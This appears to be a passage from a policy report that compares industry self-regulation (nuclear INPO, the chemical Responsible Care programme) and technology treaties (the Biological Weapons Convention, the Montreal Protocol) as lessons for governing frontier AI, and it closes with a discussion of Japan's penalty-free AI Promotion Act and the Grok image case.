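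INPO sends teams, which can include people from other utilities, to inspect each plant. They rate it on a scale where 5 is the worst and tell its chief executive what to improve. In 2011 the teams were inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it works mostly through peer pressure, but two other bodies add weight to its findings. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, sells policies only to INPO members and considers INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, can order a plant to shut down or revoke its licence.

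The companies also share liability for accidents, since federal law has required every operator to contribute since 1975 if the damage from a major accident exceeds the first layer of insurance. Yet Trout notes that operators did not start policing each other until after the Three Mile Island accident. Shared liability was apparently not enough to make them do so until they had seen an accident.

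A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide problems. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging details about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company, shows what INPO could and could not do. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president, Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin 1988).

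INPO had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later it gave the plant its worst rating, and Pate wrote that standards were "unacceptably low". The managers reacted defensively, so Pate wrote again, sent another team and met the two top executives in private. The NRC also fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors. In October 1986 INPO found some improvement and raised the rating to 4.

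Around that time the company hired six General Electric engineers to help make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to the company's managers about how the operators behaved, and when nothing changed they told the NRC. According to an NRC notice, the agency learned on 24 March 1987 that operators had been sleeping on duty, and it ordered the plant to shut down a week later. People the company interviewed afterwards described video games, rubber-band fights and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

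INPO had therefore identified weak management as the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, but could not make the company fix it. It seems not to have known that operators were sleeping on duty, which they could easily avoid while inspectors were watching. The insurer had been entitled to INPO's reports on the plant since November 1984, but Pate's account mentions no action by the insurer before the shutdown.

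INPO had more influence once the plant was closed, because the company needed the NRC's permission to restart it. In August 1987 INPO warned the board's committee that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but its effects would not last, because nothing fundamental had changed at head office. In September it gave the plant the worst rating again. The company at first refused to show INPO the interviews, but gave way when Pate insisted. In a letter in January, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed senior management for it. Pate also asked the company to send copies to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, according to testimony by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

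Trout writes that INPO once got a plant owner's two top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. If this refers to Peach Bottom, it does not quite match INPO's letter, in which INPO openly asked the company to pass the information on. By then the NRC had kept the plant closed for nine months, after a tip from contract engineers rather than INPO.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation in the United States. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In 1989 the main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, introduced the Responsible Care programme and required all its members to adopt it.

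*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes a programme of six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered procedures, not results. They required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

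King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic emissions that American factories must report, to follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and industry.

Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to join. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each firm's permanent characteristics, but that method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Neither analysis found that members improved faster.

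King and Lenox suggest that membership could act as a "smoke screen". If outsiders cannot tell which members are making an effort, a heavy polluter can join, benefit from the programme's reputation and face less pressure to clean up. Non-members' improvement sped up after 1990, perhaps because critics turned their attention to them.

The weakness of such comparisons is that firms choose whether to join. A firm that finds pollution hard to reduce may join to get help, and will then make the programme look bad whatever its effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this partly by predicting membership from conditions at a firm's other plants. Suppose that local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. This makes it cheaper for Dow to join Responsible Care, but does nothing directly about pollution from its plant in Louisiana. A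 difference in Louisiana is then more likely to be due to the programme. (The method assumes that lessons from one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another.)

In an early version of their study, they found no effect on average. In the final version in 2013, using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 per cent a year. The change between versions is a reason for some caution about the increase, but in neither version did they find that the programme reduced pollution on average.

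Responsible Care seems to have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3 per cent. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants when they instead matched members with similar non-members.

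A likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and halts its production, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A company therefore has a reason to follow advice on preventing explosions even if nobody checks, but much less reason to spend money on reducing emissions.

### Outside certification

In 2002 the association announced that outside auditors would have to certify every member. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that industry representatives cited the new rules when they answered Lenox's criticism. The certification system started in 2005, and companies had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits.

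*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically significant change due to certification. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found the same for the probability and severity of accidents at 1,136 facilities.

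The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. Certification required a company to have a management system for setting and pursuing environmental goals but did not limit its emissions, according to a draft study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013). A plant could pass the audit and pollute as much as before. The programme also had less left to add, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of its original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

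### Why the nuclear programme worked better

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities (2011) | About 1,500 firms, some 160 of them members (1996) |
| Who checked | INPO inspectors | The company itself, and outside auditors from 2005 |
| What they checked | How people ran the plant | Whether the company had the right procedures |
| Competition between companies | Limited by regulation | Stronger |
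| Heaviest sanction | The NRC could close the plant | The association could expel the company, but had not done so |

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so a shared reputation alone was not enough to make self-regulation work. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of what the companies do. This is easier when the harm is a steady release of chemicals that few people notice. Publicity cannot make up for a meltdown, so nuclear companies had more reason to prevent one.

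The small number of nuclear companies and their similar technology also helped. An engineer from one reactor can judge how well another is run, and INPO could visit them all. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a national commission considered whether oil companies could copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists the obstacles, including more companies, more varied equipment and operating conditions, and executives' fears of losing trade secrets.

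Nuclear utilities had less to fear from sharing what they knew, since many did not compete directly for customers. Safety also paid for itself to some extent. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites research from 1998 linking INPO's work to fewer unplanned shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive told Camacho that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about 10 million dollars. For many utilities, caution may have been worth the cost as long as others were careful too, as in the assurance game described earlier. Chemical companies faced something closer to a prisoner's dilemma, because each could save money by not cutting emissions.

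For a company that does gain by being careless, the regulator's power matters a great deal. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, restraint never left a developer better off if the expected penalty was 1 or less, and always did if it was 2. Suppose that a plant's owner loses 10 in the same units if the plant is closed. If the regulator alone catches a careless operator one time in 20, the expected penalty is 0.5, and carelessness is still the better choice for the operator. If peer inspections raise the chance to one in five, and the regulator acts on what they find, the expected penalty is 2, and being careful is the better choice whatever the others do. But if nobody can close the plant, the expected penalty is zero even if inspectors find every breach. Peer inspection and government enforcement are complements here, because inspectors make detection more likely and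 the regulator penalizes the breaches they find.

### How much of the credit belongs to the regulator

INPO's record may therefore owe much to the NRC. King and Lenox note that Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", and suggest that INPO may have succeeded because enforceable penalties backed it. Trout cites later work by Neil Gunningham and Rees arguing that utilities maintain their self-regulation partly because stricter government rules are a constant threat. The events at Peach Bottom support this, since one NRC order achieved more there than private warnings had in two years.

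The evidence for INPO's success is also weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members. In the chemical industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, and Responsible Care might well have received the credit if every company had been a member. Nuclear plants became safer after 1979, but the NRC tightened its rules in the same years, so it is hard to separate INPO's effect from the NRC's.

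Still, the NRC probably could not have done INPO's work alone. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC also relies on INPO for part of the oversight of training.

Changes under way in 2026 may show how well INPO works with less support. The NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has defended this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, which treats self-regulation as a substitute for enforcement. Many start-ups also want to build new kinds of reactor. In April 2026, only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, although another hoped to join and three more said they might. Most of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not yet seen INPO's methods save them money. An accident at one of them could still damage the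 whole industry.

### Which conditions frontier AI developers meet

Several writers on AI policy look to nuclear power for lessons. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals to borrow the nuclear industry's incident reporting and its principle that operators must show that risks stay below a set level. The paper finds researchers fairly optimistic about adapting such methods to domestic AI regulation.

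Frontier AI developers clearly meet one of the conditions that helped INPO, because there are only a handful of them, as *From Principles to Rules* (2024) observes. They also partly meet another, a shared fate. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to turn the public and regulators against all developers, including the careful ones. But nuclear companies knew before 1979 that an accident at one would harm them all, and they did not organise until one happened, so AI developers might also wait for a disaster.

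The AI industry mostly lacks the other conditions. AI developers compete directly, and Trout argues that each has a strong incentive to cut corners on safety while its rivals bear much of the damage to the industry's reputation. Sharing a safety method may also reveal commercially valuable information about a model. Competition law can make cooperation harder too. In the chemical industry, antitrust rules limited the association's ability to penalise members.

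Developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Even if developers let rivals inspect their work, standards for frontier AI are still changing, so the inspectors would have less to judge by than INPO's, who know what a well-run control room looks like. An AI inspectorate could easily end up certifying paperwork, as the chemical industry's auditors did.

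No American agency licenses AI models by law as the NRC licenses reactors, although the government can pressure developers in other ways. *From Principles to Rules* concludes that developers' incentives make close oversight necessary. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that self-regulation alone is probably insufficient but could help build the institutions that formal regulation will need.

Peer review could still help developers who mean well. Trout describes the unilateralist's curse. If several developers independently judge whether a powerful system is safe to release, the most optimistic one may release it by mistake, and the risk grows with the number of developers. Sharing information could correct such a mistake without any penalty, if the developer is willing to listen.

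Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they own together. They could use their votes on its board to influence each other's safety practices, and a government mandate could protect this cooperation from antitrust claims. This would supply some of the missing conditions, but Peach Bottom is a reason to doubt that it would be enough. The plant's owner already had a mutual insurer with access to critical inspection reports, yet the plant kept running until the NRC closed it.

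## Two technology treaties: biological weapons and the ozone layer

No court or regulator has the power over states that the NRC has over the owners of American reactors, so rival states that agree to give up a dangerous technology depend more on trust. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and one of its founding members violated it on a huge scale for well over a decade. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has also been seriously breached, but scientists discovered the breach by measuring the air, and emissions then fell.

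### A ban that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins in types or amounts that have no peaceful justification. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and it accepted a treaty without inspections.

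The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially worked on vaccines and other civilian products. Their scientists secretly developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons, and the programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

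In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory but could not prove it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Matthew Meselson and colleagues interviewed victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), they showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

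The decisive evidence came from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989. British and American leaders then privately confronted Mikhail Gorbachev, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed that year to visit each other's sites, but the visits soon stopped, and Russia never opened its military biological laboratories.

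The lack of inspections also made it hard for a country that complied to prove it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that people in the Soviet programme did not believe the Americans had really stopped. The Americans had no routine way to show them that they had. The United States was trustworthy in this matter but was not trusted, while the Soviet Union received some trust it did not deserve.

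Even so, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the treaty talks, says the convention has played a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. That may be right, but most countries probably never wanted such weapons, which are hard to control and can infect the attacker's own people. If so, the ban needs little enforcement against those countries.

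### The search for a way to verify

Biological work is hard to inspect because the same equipment can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Inspectors therefore often have to judge the purpose of the work, which no instrument can measure. A weapons programme can also start from a tiny sample, and its staff may be able to clean up before inspectors arrive.

From 1995 to 2001 the members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiators argued that the measures would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets without catching a determined cheat. A few visits could easily have missed a hidden programme, but secrecy about defensive work also breeds suspicion. Weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times*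 revealed that American agencies had secretly built a model of a Soviet germ bomb and a small plant that could produce bacteria, to study the threat.

Talks on verification resumed in a working group that the members set up in 2022. By the end of its August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, formally or informally. The figure overstates their progress, because the group decides by consensus and every agreed paragraph lapses if the whole text fails. CBW Events reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, while the United States questioned whether any verification arrangements should be "legally-binding". According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), members also remained deeply divided over export controls on biological materials and technology.

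The group began its last session on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres noted in a message to the delegates that the convention still offers no way to verify compliance. Even full agreement would not change that soon, because on verification the delegates were mainly negotiating what a further working group should discuss.

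### Why countries joined the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Each member must report how much of these chemicals it produces, imports and exports, and may not trade them with countries outside the treaty. Poorer countries received extra time and, from 1991, money from a Multilateral Fund to help them switch to substitutes.

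In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions changed countries' incentives. A country that stayed out of the treaty could hope to sell CFCs to the rest of the world, but as more countries joined, it lost both customers and suppliers. Once enough had joined, it was better off joining too. The loss of trade had an effect similar to that of the penalty in the earlier example, which turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

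For rich countries, the benefits of restraint also far exceeded the cost. The American government estimated in the 1980s that phasing out CFCs would cost the United States about 21 billion dollars. It put the benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than a trillion dollars even if no other country acted. A country in that position does best to restrain itself whatever it expects others to do, so it needs neither trust nor the threat of a penalty.

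The Multilateral Fund still matters to countries that find the change expensive. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027–29, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. Almost half was left over from earlier years. The Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

### The return of a banned gas

Reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, had been close to zero since 2006, and the treaty banned production worldwide from 2010. The gas was still leaking from old foam and refrigeration equipment, but scientists expected its atmospheric concentration to fall faster and faster. Instead, the decline slowed by about half after 2012.

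*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Air carrying industrial pollution from eastern Asia to an observatory in Hawaii had also begun to contain extra CFC-11.

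Changes in atmospheric circulation could account for at most half of the estimated rise. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from foam, but old products would have had to leak twice as fast as they did 15 years earlier to explain the figures. Montzka and colleagues concluded that someone was probably making the gas again without reporting it.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues then used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* explains that the measurements could not show which industry was responsible. That information came from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, which gathered evidence from Chinese foam makers in 2018 and called their use of CFC-11 "widespread and pervasive".

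The Chinese government disputed the scale. China Daily reported in May 2019 that officials had found no large-scale use of the gas in foam. The government's account, UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), describes inspections of 1,172 firms in 2018. Officials tested products from 394 of them and fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan, roughly 200,000 dollars. They tested another 322 firms the next summer and sent suspicious samples from 37 of them to laboratories for a second test.

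Officials also destroyed three illegal factories, one of them hidden behind a seafood workshop. They found about 43 tonnes of CFC-11 there, less than 1 per cent of eastern China's extra emissions in a single year. The comparison suggests that officials did not find every producer, although a factory may make far more in a year than it has in stock on the day of a raid.

Emissions nevertheless fell sharply, according to the *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) from NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the monitoring networks.

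| CFC-11 emissions per year (thousand tonnes) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–12 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| Peak years (2014–18 for the world, 2014–17 for eastern China) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent (plus or minus 30 points) of the global fall. Related gases suggest that illegal production there was already declining during 2017 and 2018. Some of the decline may therefore have come before the first raids in July 2018, so the crackdown may not have caused all of it.

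Stephen Montzka said in a statement from CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, that the episode was a "major test" and that the treaty appeared to have passed. China had reasons to act besides embarrassment. According to Climate Home News' *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production*, the treaty's members made financial penalties possible by involving the Multilateral Fund in their response. It is hard to say how much this threat mattered, because illegal firms in China were also competing with legal ones, which gave the government another reason to act. Ten Chinese chemical producers helped to fund rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production.

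A more lasting reform was to monitor production of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 Chinese firms produced it as a by-product, so officials could station inspectors at all of them and require automatic monitoring, which is much easier than searching thousands of foam makers for CFC-11.

Monitoring from afar has limits too. The rise in emissions began about five years before the findings were published. NOAA could not tell where the rest of the extra emissions came from, because large parts of the world have no suitable monitoring stations. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new stations but could not agree on how to run them. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the treaty controls, because measured emissions still do not match what countries report.

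### How rivals can earn trust

In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd argues that states can come to trust each other without a common enforcer. He defines a trustworthy state as one that would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A rival cannot see a state's motives, and promises don't help because an untrustworthy state would make them too. A costly signal can help because it is an act that only a trustworthy state would find worthwhile.

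A large sacrifice is not necessarily a convincing one. In the earlier example with two AI developers, each got 4 if both held back and 2 if both raced. A developer that raced while the other held back got 3 if it was trustworthy and 5 if it was not. Suppose the parties are now states, and one will race unless the other first makes a convincing sacrifice.

A trustworthy state that makes the sacrifice ends up with 4 minus what it gives up, so it will give up as much as 2. An untrustworthy state, which plans to race as soon as its rival relaxes, ends up with 5 minus what it gives up, so it will give up as much as 3. If the sacrifice is the same size for both, the untrustworthy state will make any sacrifice that the trustworthy state would.

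A useful signal must therefore cost the cheat more. Destroying missiles suited to a surprise attack might cost 1 to a state that never meant to use them and 4 to a state that did. The honest state gets 3 by destroying them, which is better than 2, while the cheat would get 1 and keeps its missiles. (This is a simplification of Kydd's model, in which states can signal by cooperating first when less is at stake.)

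Kydd applies the theory to the end of the Cold War. In a 1987 treaty, Gorbachev agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans and to let inspectors watch. The next year he announced a cut of 500,000 troops, and in 1989 the Soviet Union allowed its allies in eastern Europe to break away. A government planning to attack western Europe would hardly have done these things, and Western leaders gradually changed their minds about Soviet intentions.

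But the Soviet Union ran its secret biological weapons programme throughout those years. The signals were good evidence of Soviet intentions in Europe, but not of what Biopreparat was doing. A state can be trustworthy in one area and cheat in another, particularly one that nobody can observe. Joining the Biological Weapons Convention was a poor signal for the same reason, because a country that meant to keep its weapons could hide them and gave up nothing by signing.

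### Trusting leaders and trusting countries

Brian Rathbun argues in *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012) that some leaders do not need such signals before they cooperate. The book applies the idea of generalised trust to politicians. A trusting leader assumes that most states will return cooperation, and so sees an assurance game where a distrustful leader sees a prisoner's dilemma. Rathbun uses this difference to explain why Democrats were generally more willing than Republicans to bind the United States to the League of Nations, the United Nations and NATO.

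On this view, trust can come before institutions and help to create them, much as trusting citizens may support stronger treaties. No survey measured how trusting leaders such as Woodrow Wilson were, so Rathbun has to infer it largely from their party and what they said and did. The biological weapons ban also fits the theory poorly. Richard Nixon was not a trusting president, but he accepted the ban without inspections because the United States had little use for the weapons.

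If leaders' dispositions matter, a country's average trust score is a poor guide to its diplomacy, since the same public can elect very different leaders and many governments do not answer to voters. The history of the two treaties offers little evidence that the score predicts conduct toward rivals. In the World Values Survey of 1990, while the Soviet biological weapons programme was still running, about 37 per cent of Russians said that most people can be trusted. Fewer than a quarter of the French did, yet nobody has uncovered a French breach of the convention on a scale close to the Soviet one. China, whose high score may partly reflect trust in a narrow circle of people, was the main known source of the new CFC-11. However, firms seem to have been responsible for that breach, and the government acted against them.

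The Montreal Protocol allows a broader comparison because every country in the Pew Research Center's table belongs to it, from Sweden, with trust at 83 per cent, to Turkey, at 14. Almost all of the banned production has ended, so countries with very different levels of trust complied under the same combination of reporting, trade restrictions and money. This is a loose test because compliance varies so little, and a few famous breaches cannot rule out a weak effect of trust. But those breaches do make it unwise to infer from a survey how a government will treat its rivals.

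### Which treaty an AI agreement would resemble

The treaties differ in more than verification. CFCs had affordable substitutes. They also spread around the world, so any country can measure them, while a biological laboratory emits nothing that other countries can measure in this way.

AI development falls between these two cases. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) lists ways to look for undeclared projects, including satellite images, energy use, customs data and whistleblowers. Few companies can make the chips, so inspectors could track them from the factory, as Chinese officials now track carbon tetrachloride.

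Finding a data centre does not reveal what its owner is doing with it. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a training record. Inspectors could then check whether the fingerprints on a sample of chips matched the record.

The sample could be fairly small. If a forbidden project used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 registered chips, inspectors who picked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But they would learn nothing about unregistered chips, so Shavit also proposes monitoring the chip supply.

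*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is cautiously optimistic. It describes six largely independent approaches, based on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. To cheat, a state would have to defeat several of them at once. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of the technology, and states would need confidence that the devices did not leak their secrets. The United States rejected the biological protocol partly over the same concern.

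How closely an AI agreement resembles either treaty depends on what it bans. A limit on very large training runs would be more like the Montreal Protocol, because such runs need scarce equipment that inspectors can count. A ban on certain research, or on small models that people can copy and modify, would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention. The boundary may also move, since better methods let developers train the same model with fewer chips. (Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sorts possible agreements into tiers, which belong with the slowdown proposals of 2026.)

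States have weaker incentives to restrict AI than they had to restrict biological weapons or CFCs. Many governments thought biological agents made poor weapons, and CFCs had substitutes, but states expect large economic and military gains from AI and have no obvious substitute for it. A breach of the ozone treaty went unexplained for five years, yet NOAA expects the lasting damage to be limited. An AI developer could train several generations of models in that time, so inspectors would need to detect a forbidden project within months, while other states still had time to respond.

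## Japan's AI law without penalties

Rival states that sign a treaty have no authority above them, but a national government can fine companies that do business in its territory. In May 2025, Japan's parliament passed the country's first AI law, the AI Promotion Act, which requires companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for those that refuse. Some companies refused, and in November 2026 the government outlined a bill to add penalties.

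### What the Act requires

Most of the Act's 28 articles concern research, education and planning. Article 7 contains the main duty on business. In the official English text, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), companies that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with government measures, while universities and citizens only have to "endeavor" to do so.

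Under Article 16, the government studies trends in AI and analyses cases in which improper development or use has infringed people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice and information, or take "other necessary measures". The Act gives officials no power to search an office or demand documents. It also does not expressly let them publish the names of companies that refuse to cooperate, though "other necessary measures" may allow this.

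The government issues guidelines under the Act. One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, warns companies not to treat the lack of penalties as a reason to do nothing, because the guidelines set the standards of conduct in practice. Other Japanese laws do carry penalties. When a member of parliament asked about sexual deepfakes in May 2025, the minister Minoru Kiuchi answered that officials would use Article 16 of the Act where existing law could not easily deal with a case, according to *性的ディープフェイクへAI法でどう対応するか* by 国会まるごとナビ, a guide to parliamentary debates.

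The expert panel that did the preparatory work for the Act wanted legal rules only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, according to Jiji Press' *AI事業者協力へ法整備 司令塔機能強化、国家戦略も* (2024). It also feared that heavy regulation would hold back innovation. According to an overview by Japan's Cabinet Office, the country introduced the law because it was lagging behind in AI and many citizens were worried about the technology.

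### The request to X

A case like the one Kiuchi had described came up in January 2026. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI on the social network X, were making sexualised images of real women and children. The Cabinet Office asked X to fix the problem, but X had not responded by 16 January, Reuters reported (Kaneko, 2026, *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images*). Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures, if nothing improved. Guidance under the AI law would also come only if nothing improved, according to the news agency Bernama. Officials thus started with an informal request and did not yet give even the advice that the Act allowed.

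xAI had announced changes two days earlier. It said it had stopped users from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, and had blocked them from generating such images in places where this was illegal. Japan's request probably deserves little of the credit. California's attorney general opened an investigation on the same day, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports, Britain and Canada were pursuing their own, and Malaysia and Indonesia had temporarily blocked Grok. The European Commission followed on 26 January with an inquiry under the Digital Services Act, a law with large fines (Rankin (2026), in *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images made by Grok*, covered it for the Guardian). Japan may have benefited from the enforcement powers of other governments.

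In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. They allege that Grok produced child sexual abuse material and that the company ignored safety measures, according to ITmedia NEWS's *SpaceXをオレゴン州とバージニア州が提訴 Grokの性的画像生成で* (2026). X says it has strengthened its protections.

The government working group that reviewed the Act in the autumn provided stronger evidence. Some businesses had not cooperated with officials' inquiries under Article 16, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group's outline does not name these businesses or describe the inquiries, so it is unclear whether X was one of them. It also omits the number of companies that did cooperate, which is needed to judge how badly the voluntary approach had failed.

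Members of the group said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). One pointed out that Article 16 is written for cases where someone's rights have already been harmed, so it is unclear whether officials can ask about a danger in advance. Another noted that sector laws mostly deal with the use of AI and leave the development and testing of models unregulated. These gaps may matter as much as the lack of fines when a technology could cause a disaster.

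### Trust and assurance

Japan's trust score is only slightly above the median for the high-income countries in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, so a trusting culture probably doesn't explain the Act.

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi offered a different account of why people cooperate in Japan. In *Trust and Commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), Toshio and Midori Yamagishi separate trust from assurance. Trust is the belief that someone's character will lead them to behave decently even when they could gain by cheating. Assurance is the expectation that someone will behave because they would lose too much by cheating, usually because they are tied to the people they would cheat. A shopkeeper may give credit to a family that has lived next door for thirty years without having any opinion of their honesty, because the family can't easily move away and the whole street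 would hear about an unpaid bill.

The Yamagishis surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 Americans. The Americans trusted people in general more, while the Japanese saw more advantage in dealing with others through personal connections. The researchers argued that lasting relationships give people security, leaving them little need to learn to trust outsiders.

If so, Japanese people should cooperate less than Americans when nobody can watch or punish them. Yamagishi tested this in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System in the United States and Japan* (1988), in which groups of students who did not know each other chose how much money to contribute for the others' benefit. Without sanctions, the American students contributed more. When students could also pay into a fund that fined the lowest contributor, contributions rose in both countries and the difference nearly disappeared. In a related experiment,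 Japanese students were more willing than Americans to leave a group and work alone, even when this meant earning less.

Assurance also occurs outside Japan. In a trading experiment that Yamagishi, Karen Cook and Motoki Watabe published in 1998, Japanese and American participants tended to stay with a familiar partner when strangers could cheat them, and this tendency was stronger among less trusting people.

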